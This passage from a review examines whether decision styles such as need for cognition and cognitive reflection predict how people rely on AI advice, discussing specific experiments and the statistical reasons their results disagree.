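- Two studies of music recommendations disagreed. Need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on people's confidence when they had to open the explanations themselves, but made no difference when the explanations were always visible.

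From this history, Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition matters mainly when people have to take an extra step, such as requesting an explanation or giving their own answer first. That makes sense because the trait describes what people choose to do, and if everyone must look at the explanation, those who would have skipped it look too. But the dermatologists did give their own answers first, and the trait still predicted nothing, so answering first is not enough by itself to make the trait matter.

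#### Loan applications with explanations

Cau and Spano's own experiment gave some participants explanations, which the dermatologists had not received. They recruited 288 people through Prolific and asked each to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, a second saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four more saw the same information plus one of four types of explanation. The AI was right on five of the eight applications, although the researchers truthfully told participants that it had been 83% accurate in testing.

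Cau and Spano expected people with an above-average need for cognition to benefit more from explanations and to find the task easier. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, they found no difference in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult people rated the task (p = .47). The accuracy result rules out a large effect. If people with a low need for cognition judged 60% of applications correctly, the 95% range for those with a high need for cognition would be about 56% to 65%.

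Both groups also said that, of the information on the screen, the applicant's details mattered most to their decision, followed by the explanation and then the information about the AI's prediction. The researchers had expected people with a low need for cognition to skip the explanation and rely on the prediction.

However, they did not test whether need for cognition was related to reliance, which can differ between groups even when their accuracy is the same. They also split participants at the median, which makes a weak link harder to detect. Their result counts against personalising explanations by need for cognition, but it does not show whether the trait predicts who follows wrong advice.

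### Wrong answers from ChatGPT

The strongest evidence for need for cognition comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult ChatGPT on each. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

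In the first experiment, 238 people had access to ChatGPT and 121 worked alone. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when ChatGPT was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

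The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because some participants would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the AI misled people.

Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition, trust in AI and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). For each trait, the table gives the odds ratio for a person who scores one standard deviation higher. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

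| | Consulting the AI | Following it once consulted | Solving the puzzle when the AI was set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |

People who enjoyed thinking did better when the AI was wrong, and the clearest reason was that they consulted it less. Intelligent people did better mainly because they rejected its wrong answers. The difference matters for professionals because those who don't consult the AI miss its help when it is right, and they can't avoid its wrong answers this way if a system displays them automatically.

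In the second experiment, need for cognition also did not reliably predict whether people followed the AI once they had consulted it (p = .16). It did have a protective effect when Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, from 1,372 people. Among those who consulted the AI when it was wrong, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following it rather than overriding it with the right answer (odds ratio 0.46). Intelligence had a somewhat stronger protective effect (0.37), while trust in AI greatly increased the odds of following the wrong advice (4.36).

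Need for cognition was probably not just a proxy for intelligence, because all the correlations between traits in the first experiment were between about −.19 and .19. But the pooled result depends on puzzles that anyone can solve with a few minutes of careful thought. A dermatologist cannot tell whether a mole is malignant just by thinking carefully, so willingness to think may help her less than knowing what melanomas look like.

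Shaw and Nave also gave the first group a questionnaire on need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Need for closure did not predict how often people consulted the AI, but those who scored higher were more likely to adopt its answers (p = .036). This trait is closer to a decision style than intelligence is. The result is worth testing again because it was one of many and only just significant.

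Circumstances mattered as well as traits. In the third experiment, some participants earned a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%.

#### Asking less and resisting more

Other recent work only partly supports the idea that people who enjoy thinking ask AI for less help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested this and found no significant link between need for cognition and using AI on a task (p = .50). Participants' general attitude towards AI did predict its use (p < .001).

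There is more support for the idea that people with a high need for cognition resist AI better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Those with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion. However, the questions on need for cognition were part of a longer scale of susceptibility to persuasion, and within single experiments that scale was only weakly and inconsistently linked to the outcome.

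The chatbot argued for both true and false answers, so need for cognition would improve reliance only if it reduced persuasion more for the false ones.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

The Cognitive Reflection Test scores people's answers to problems, not their descriptions of themselves. In one such problem, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, and the question is how much the pen costs. Most people immediately think of 20p, but then the notebook alone would cost £2.20. The pen must therefore cost 10p and the notebook £2.10.

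To get this right, a person needs the disposition to doubt the first answer and the ability to work out the correct one, in this case with simple algebra. Shaw and Nave describe a similar distinction, drawn by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, between the mind's processing capacity and its habits of reflection. Someone with a low score may never have doubted 20p, or may have doubted it and got stuck. Someone quick at maths might score full marks without enjoying the problems or hesitating over them.

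In the 2020 study of model-building software, the Cognitive Reflection Test overlapped with ability: its scores grouped with numeracy, but need for cognition did not. If people who score high on the test use AI well, it may be because they can check its arithmetic.

Researchers have tried to separate the two. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites work on a verbal version that needs no maths, and a study whose title reports that cognitive reflection predicts real-life outcomes, but no better than personality and decision styles already do. It also cites several papers on whether the test still works for people who have seen it before, and their titles suggest different answers. Prior exposure is a particular worry with online workers, who may meet the same three problems in one study after another and remember the answers.

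#### Nudging by reflection score

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, used those three problems to sort online workers into reflective (all three right), moderate (one or two right) and intuitive (none right). Each of the 202 workers judged whether 30 patients had diabetes, based on facts such as age and blood glucose. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation immediately, a third saw it after giving an answer, and a fourth saw only which two facts had influenced the AI most. The AI was 87% accurate.

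The researchers then estimated how much the AI had changed the weight each person gave to the facts. It appeared to change these weights more for reflective people than for others when its recommendation came immediately, or when it came later and agreed with the person's first answer. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people noticed how accurate the AI was.

Differences in ability could explain this more simply. Nobody in the immediate group gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers had to assume that each person would have judged patients as the average person working alone did. Reflective people may have been better than average at the task. If so, their answers would have matched an accurate AI's more often even without the advice, and the method would have counted the extra agreement as influence.

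Reliance is easiest to see when the AI contradicts a person's first answer, and in those cases the three groups did not differ significantly. Highlighting the important facts shifted intuitive people more than moderate ones, but not significantly more than reflective ones, so even this result doesn't show a clear trend from intuitive to reflective people. Only about 50 people received each form of help, so the groups were small once divided by score.

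#### Belief in invented predictions

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) asked 238 people to play an investment game and then gave them predictions about their investing behaviour. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, astrology and a personality test, but the researchers had made them all up. They expected analytic people to find the AI's predictions more credible than the astrological ones.

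They found no clear evidence of this. They added people's scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test to their scores for need for cognition. Each extra point on the combined measure was associated with a 0.13-point increase in how valid people rated the AI's prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = .065). The link with ratings of how reliable and useful it was was close to zero. A positive attitude to AI and belief in the paranormal both predicted greater belief in the AI's predictions.

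A combined score is a poor way to compare the two measures because it could mask an effect of one if the other had none. Participants also had nothing to check the predictions against, so even the most careful thinkers had little basis for judging them. The study measured belief in the predictions, and participants did not have to decide whether to invest based on them.

### Choosing an adviser and using its advice

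The earliest of these results is also one of the most encouraging for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a 2019 poster, *Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI*, Yang and Gosline asked four samples of 183 to 270 online workers to imagine that they needed advice, for example on managing an investment portfolio. Participants chose how much of the advice should come from an algorithm and how much from a human.

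People with higher reflection scores wanted more of their advice from the algorithm. Most of the correlations were between .20 and .25, although one was close to zero (.019). At a correlation of .20, the more reflective of two randomly chosen people would want more algorithmic advice about 56% of the time. Yang and Gosline suggest that organisations could encourage AI use by getting people to reflect before choosing an adviser, but a correlation cannot show that this would work.

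This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which people who enjoyed thinking consulted ChatGPT less, but the two studies offered different choices. Yang and Gosline's participants had to take advice from either an algorithm or a human, while Shaw and Nave's were comparing an algorithm with their own effort. A person could sensibly prefer an algorithm to a financial adviser and still prefer solving a puzzle to being told the answer.

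Neither choice shows what people do with the advice once they have it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured both how often people asked for advice and how much they relied on it, and found that different things predicted each. People who thought generative AI more capable asked for its advice more often, but this belief was largely unrelated to how much they relied on the advice they received. Frequent users of generative AI relied on its advice slightly more (r = .16) but did not ask for it more often.

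An example shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose an algorithm gives good investment advice 80% of the time and a human adviser does so 70% of the time. Priya, who is reflective, takes 70 of her next 100 recommendations from the algorithm, while Tom takes 40 of his.

| | Good advice from the algorithm | Good advice from the human | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 56 | 21 | 77 |
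| Tom | 32 | 42 | 74 |

Priya gains three good recommendations by preferring the better adviser, and she makes 77 good decisions if she follows every recommendation. Tom makes 87 if he spots half of his 26 bad recommendations and makes a good decision instead. Priya would be the better prospect for an AI system on Yang and Gosline's measure, even though Tom would make better use of one.

A hospital that installs a diagnostic aid has already chosen the adviser for its dermatologists. It needs to predict which of them will notice the aid's five wrong answers in 24, and a dermatologist's preference for algorithms over people does not indicate that.

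## Why the studies disagree

Need for cognition did not predict how dermatologists used an AI's advice, but in Shaw and Nave's pooled data it roughly halved the odds of following ChatGPT's wrong answers. Maximisers found algorithms irritating in Kim's studies but were keener to use them in Silber's. The table compares the main cases, including two with air traffic controllers: the Shannon experiment (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*) and the later MAHALO trials.

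| Study and participants | Trait or style | Task | Outcome | Could the advice be wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meissner and Keding in MIT Sloan Management Review: 140 executives | Four decision styles | Imaginary investment | Amount they would invest | Not scored | Up to 18% more, depending on style |
| Mei and colleagues: 810 volunteers | Buck-passing, vigilance, hypervigilance | Food facts and myths | Consulting the AI, reported reliance | Yes, on four statements in ten | Buck-passers reported more reliance |
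| Riefle and colleagues: 210 participants | Rational and intuitive styles | Reading explanations | Understanding | Not relevant to the outcome | Explanations should suit the user's style |
| Kim: 151 and 100 online participants | Maximising (high standards) | Algorithms in general, choosing a cheese | Reactance, willingness | No advice given | More reactance, no less willingness |
| Silber and colleagues: 140 and 276 participants | Maximising | Retirement portfolio | Willingness | Not relevant to the outcome | More willingness |
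| Krakowski and colleagues: pharmaceutical sales staff | Adaptor or innovator | Selling medicines | Meetings and sales | Not scored | Sales up 16% with tailoring, down 20% without |
| Westin and colleagues, Shannon: 16 controllers | Own recorded solutions | Keeping aircraft apart | Acceptance | No | 75% for matching advice, 57% for other advice |
| Westin and colleagues, MAHALO: 32 controllers | Own recorded solutions | Keeping aircraft apart | Acceptance, agreement | Not varied | No kind of advice was best everywhere |
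| Küper and colleagues: 223 dermatologists | Need for cognition | Skin lesions | Trust, weight of advice, appropriate reliance | Yes, on 5 lesions in 24 | No effect found |
| Shaw and Nave: 1,372 people | Need for cognition | Reasoning puzzles | Following wrong answers | Yes | Less following |
| Xavier and colleagues: 549 professionals | Mindfulness, creative confidence | Marketing budget | Any revision | Not varied | No main effects, one interaction |

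Only the dermatologists judged cases from their own field with advice that the researchers knew was wrong in places. Most of the encouraging results concern outcomes such as sales, willingness or the size of an investment, rather than appropriate reliance. Some of the studies therefore seem to conflict only because they measured different things. Other conflicts remain and have several possible causes.

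### Steady habits that questionnaires miss

Style scores can predict reliance only if people treat advice consistently. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. Online participants spent 20 minutes using logical rules to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The study measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a participant copied.

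In two experiments, with 159 and 316 people, participants who had AI help were split into heavier and lighter overreliers. In both experiments, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half. The test statistics imply that between 67% and 71% of people stayed in the same group, compared with 50% by chance. If overreliance follows a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about .5 to .6 between the two halves.

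One exception came from the first experiment, in which participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. When the first block had no countdown, behaviour in it did not predict behaviour in the other three. That analysis included only 41 people, so it could have missed a moderate link. But the researchers also noticed that people kept working fast after the countdown disappeared, so the habit may partly have formed during the session.

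In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether personality, need for cognition or self-rated performance under pressure predicted overreliance. None was a statistically significant predictor, though a few came close. The researchers partly blame their short questionnaires, which had four questions on need for cognition and two to four on each personality trait. They also suspect that the puzzles were enjoyable enough to make everyone think.

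The consistent part of people's overreliance may also reflect differences in skill rather than preference. Someone who finds the rules hard to follow will struggle in both halves and copy the AI in both. Questionnaires about how much people enjoy thinking would not fully measure this difficulty. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, intelligence protected people from wrong answers somewhat better than need for cognition did.

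Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both*, found a similar gap between behaviour and trait scores. In their experiment, 216 people in the United Kingdom judged whether each of 20 patients had heart disease and whether the home team had won each of 20 football matches. They saw the AI's answer only when it differed from their own. Some people switched to the AI's answer far more readily than others, even after the researchers allowed for personality, age, confidence and attitudes to AI. A person one standard deviation above average on this unexplained tendency had at least three times the average person's odds of switching.

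Of the Big Five personality traits, only openness predicted switching, with more open people switching less (p = .035). When researchers test five traits that have no effect, they still have about a 23% chance of at least one significant result.

A habit that is stable for 20 minutes may change within a month. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that when the Shannon controllers saw their own solutions again after about three weeks, they rejected 61 of the 256, perhaps because their preferences had changed. Even a good questionnaire cannot predict behaviour that changes from month to month if people complete it only once.

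### A different style for each kind of decision

In most style questionnaires, people report how they make decisions in general. Pachur and Spaar (2015), in *Domain-specific preferences for intuition and deliberation in decision making*, tested whether the answers hold for particular decisions. They gave 149 students at the University of Basel a general questionnaire with items from several existing questionnaires, including the Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI) and the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS). The students also completed six versions of it, about choosing a partner, clothes, a restaurant, a doctor, an electronic device and a holiday.

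On average, students favoured intuition for partners, clothes and restaurants, and deliberation for doctors and electronics. Scores varied slightly more across the six domains for the same student than they did between students. General intuition scores correlated at .47 with intuition in choosing a partner, .31 in choosing a doctor and .25 in choosing electronics. For deliberation, the correlations ranged from .27 to .58.

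Measurement error explains little of why people's decision styles differ from one kind of decision to another, because every version of the questionnaire had an alpha of at least .77. For example, relying on intuition in decisions about partners correlated at .39 with relying on it in decisions about holidays, and correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only to .44.

Such weak links can hide a real effect of style. Suppose doctors' intuition scores for medical decisions correlate at .30 with their reliance on a diagnostic AI, and general intuition affects reliance only through medical intuition. If the two kinds of intuition correlate at .31, the general score will correlate with reliance at .31 × .30, or about .09. A researcher would need about 900 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

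Pachur and Spaar conclude that studies with general questionnaires may have underestimated the effects of decision style. Rewriting the items for a particular job is an obvious remedy, but the scores may then partly reflect self-rated expertise. In all six of Pachur and Spaar's domains, students who rated themselves as more expert also had a stronger preference for intuition, with correlations between .30 and .44.

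The wording of the items may account for part of this link. One intuition item is about quickly doing the right thing because "I've often faced almost the same thing before". A dermatologist who agrees with it, with skin lesions in mind, is reporting experience as well as style. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI in Küper and colleagues' study. Researchers using such items would need to measure experience separately.

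Reliance also varies between domains. When the AI disagreed with them, Kornowicz and Thommes's participants switched to its answer in 54% of heart disease cases and 38% of football matches. The gap was 18 percentage points after adjustment for other differences. Everyone might have relied more on medical advice by the same amount, so the gap does not prove that different people relied most in each domain. Testing that would require correlating each person's reliance on one task with their reliance on the other.

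### Different outcomes from the same decisions

Studies can also disagree because they count different things. Campagner and colleagues applied several measures to four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their measure of appropriate reliance includes changes in confidence. For example, when the AI agrees with a clinician who was already right, she gets credit only if the agreement made her more confident.

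| Clinicians' task | Final answer agreed with the AI | Clinician changed the answer | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 51% |
| Heart traces | 79% | 10% | 52% |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 28% |

Clinicians who read X-rays and those who read MRI scans agreed with the AI about equally often, but the X-ray group changed four times as many answers. Only seven people read the X-rays, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, if groups can rank differently depending on the measure, individuals can too, and a style score that predicts agreement with the AI may not predict who changes an answer.

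In the MRI study, only about half of the changes brought the clinician into agreement with the AI. If we counted all changes together, we would class the other half as the same kind of influence.

#### Revisions in either direction

Xavier and colleagues counted revisions in any direction after professionals saw ChatGPT's advice on a marketing budget. This count can hide a large difference in reliance. If 25 of 100 mindful professionals moved towards the AI's recommendation and five moved away, while 15 of 100 less mindful ones moved each way, both groups would make 30 revisions and the study would find no effect of mindfulness. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring how far each person moves towards the recommendation. They also did not vary the AI's accuracy, so even that measure would not show whether people were right to move.

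The paper is inconsistent about which way people changed their responses. In the text, 65 people increased their response and 91 decreased it, but the breakdown by sex adds up to 91 increases and 65 decreases. The average response fell from 2.69 to 2.59, which fits the text better. Neither version shows how many people moved towards the AI, because that depends on what the AI recommended to each person.

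The paper also reports a deviance (a measure of poor fit) that doesn't match the statistical model it describes. That model has two outcomes, revised or not. With 156 revisions among 549 people, its deviance would be about 655 without predictors, and adding predictors can only lower it, but the paper reports 861.76. This figure is consistent with a model with three outcomes (increase, decrease and no change), whose deviance without predictors would be about 867. If the researchers used such a model, the significant interaction between mindfulness and creative confidence may apply to only one direction of change.

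#### Preferences and behaviour

People's stated preferences are another outcome, and they can differ from how much people rely on AI. Kornowicz and Thommes let half of their participants decide whether experts, an algorithm or a combination of the two would choose the information that the AI used. They picked the combination 48% of the time, experts alone 32% and an algorithm alone 20%. Yet participants relied on the AI to a similar extent regardless of the method, and being allowed to choose made no significant difference to reliance either.

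Kim and Silber measured only attitudes, so what maximisers do with an algorithm's advice could differ from their findings in the same way.

### Small effects, noisy scores and many tests

Two sound studies of the same effect can still produce different results by chance. Suppose the true correlation between a style score and reliance is .15, which would be typical of this field. The score then explains .15², or about 2%, of the variation in reliance. A study needs about 347 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size. Even if two teams each recruit 347 people, there is a 32% chance that one will find a significant effect and the other will not.

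Small samples make such conflicts worse. A study of 35 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about .46 but only about a 14% chance of detecting one of .15, so roughly six in seven such studies would miss the weaker correlation. The seventh would overstate it, because with 35 people a correlation has to be at least .33 to be significant. The studies would then appear to disagree, although all of them had measured the same weak correlation.

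Sample size matters less when researchers compare each person's responses to different kinds of advice. The Shannon experiment detected an 18-point difference with only 16 controllers because every controller received both matching and non-matching advice. A study of whether planners accept more advice than other controllers could not use this method because it would have to compare different people.

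#### Measurement error

Error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Pachur and Spaar give the standard formula for correcting this, which also works in reverse:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .70 and the measure of reliance has a reliability of .50, a true correlation of .30 will appear as:

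.30 × √(.70 × .50) = .18

A study would need about 247 people to detect a correlation of .18, but only 85 to detect one of .30. A reliability of .50 is realistic for a measure of reliance, because reliance in the two halves of Swaroop and colleagues' sessions correlated at about .5 to .6.

Measures of appropriate reliance can be much less reliable, because so few cases count towards them. In Küper and colleagues' study, 223 dermatologists gave a right answer and then received wrong advice in only 569 cases, an average of 2.6 each. A dermatologist with two such cases scored 100% for keeping both right answers and 50% for keeping only one.

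With so few cases, chance alone would give dermatologists' scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability of the scores would be about .32. The need-for-cognition questionnaire had an alpha of .8. With this much error in the two measures, a true correlation of .30 between need for cognition and keeping right answers would appear as about .15, and the study had too few dermatologists to detect a correlation that small reliably. Giving wrong advice on 20 more lesions would make the correlation easier to detect than improving the questionnaire would, though doctors might stop trusting an AI that was wrong so often.

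#### Many tests

The more links researchers test, the more likely they are to find a false one. Suppose a team gives professionals the CoSI, the Decision Styles Scale and a short maximisation scale, which together produce six scores. The team tests each score against trust, weight of advice, switching to right advice and keeping right answers. That makes 24 tests. If none of the scores has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is:

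1 − .95²⁴ = .71

If two teams ran this study, both would get a significant result about half the time, but rarely the same one. One paper might report that planners trust AI too much, and the other that maximisers ignore good advice. Readers would look for a psychological reason for the difference, although chance had produced both results. In practice the tests would overlap, because trust and reliance are correlated, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

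Xavier and colleagues predicted the interaction they found (p = .034), which makes it more credible. But they also tested main effects, an interaction between mindfulness and communal traits such as warmth (p = .030) and a three-way interaction (p = .066). Their predicted interaction would not remain significant after a strict correction for even two tests.

Researchers who run 24 tests can guard against false positives by requiring p to be below .05 / 24, or about .002. Detecting a correlation of .15 then takes about 675 people, compared with 347 at the .05 threshold. If researchers name one main prediction in advance, they can test it at .05 with the smaller sample.

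### The case for expecting more

Researchers who still expect style to be useful can cite most of these problems in their defence, because short questionnaires, general items and unreliable outcome measures all hide real effects. A weak correlation in a published study may therefore understate the true one. ESCP's *To successfully integrate AI into strategic decision making processes* argues that firms that ignore the human side, including leaders' decision styles, will understand only half of how AI and human judgement work together.

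The argument from measurement error applies only partly, however, to an employer who wants to predict how staff will actually behave over many decisions. Error in a researcher's measure of reliance does not affect her, but error in the questionnaire does, because she has only its scores to predict from. If the true correlation were .30 and the questionnaire's reliability were .70, the scores would correlate with behaviour at about .25 and explain about 6% of the variation in staff behaviour.

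Another defence of style as a predictor is that its effect depends on how well it fits working conditions. A study that tests only for main effects could miss this completely. Krakowski and colleagues' tailored arrangements raised sales, but the study had no mismatched group, so it can't show whether the fit was responsible.

The study in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) is large enough to meet the objection about small samples. The researchers randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents instructed to show different levels of the Big Five traits. The pairs made 7,266 advertisements for a think tank. The researchers tested the advertisements on the social network X and had 1,995 people rate them. Both the people's traits and the agents' traits were related to how good the advertisements were and how well the pairs worked together.

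The experiment had enough participants to detect a correlation as small as .08, so its results make it hard to argue that personal traits never matter when people work with AI. However, it measured personality rather than cognitive style, and writing an advertisement doesn't require deciding whether a diagnosis or forecast is right. A trait could improve the writing without helping people spot errors.

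Even a weak predictor can be worth using if it is quick to measure. Suppose a hospital with 500 doctors wants to give extra training to the 100 who copy the most AI mistakes. Choosing 100 doctors at random would reach about 20 of them. Choosing the 100 with the highest scores on a ten-minute questionnaire that correlates with copying at .15 would reach about 26, but the other 74 places would still go to doctors who are not among the 100 who copy the most.

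Swaroop and colleagues, whose questionnaires failed to predict overreliance, suggest instead that a system could track how a person uses its advice and adapt. If early behaviour correlated with later behaviour at .55, roughly as it did in their sessions, the hospital would reach about 46 of the 100 doctors. It would need cases with known answers to tell copied mistakes from sensible agreement.

Their data also suggest using such information to decide who should answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Under time pressure, heavier overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. Lighter overreliers did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw it immediately. The researchers found this pattern by exploring data they had already collected, so someone still needs to build a system that sorts people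 this way and test whether it improves their decisions.
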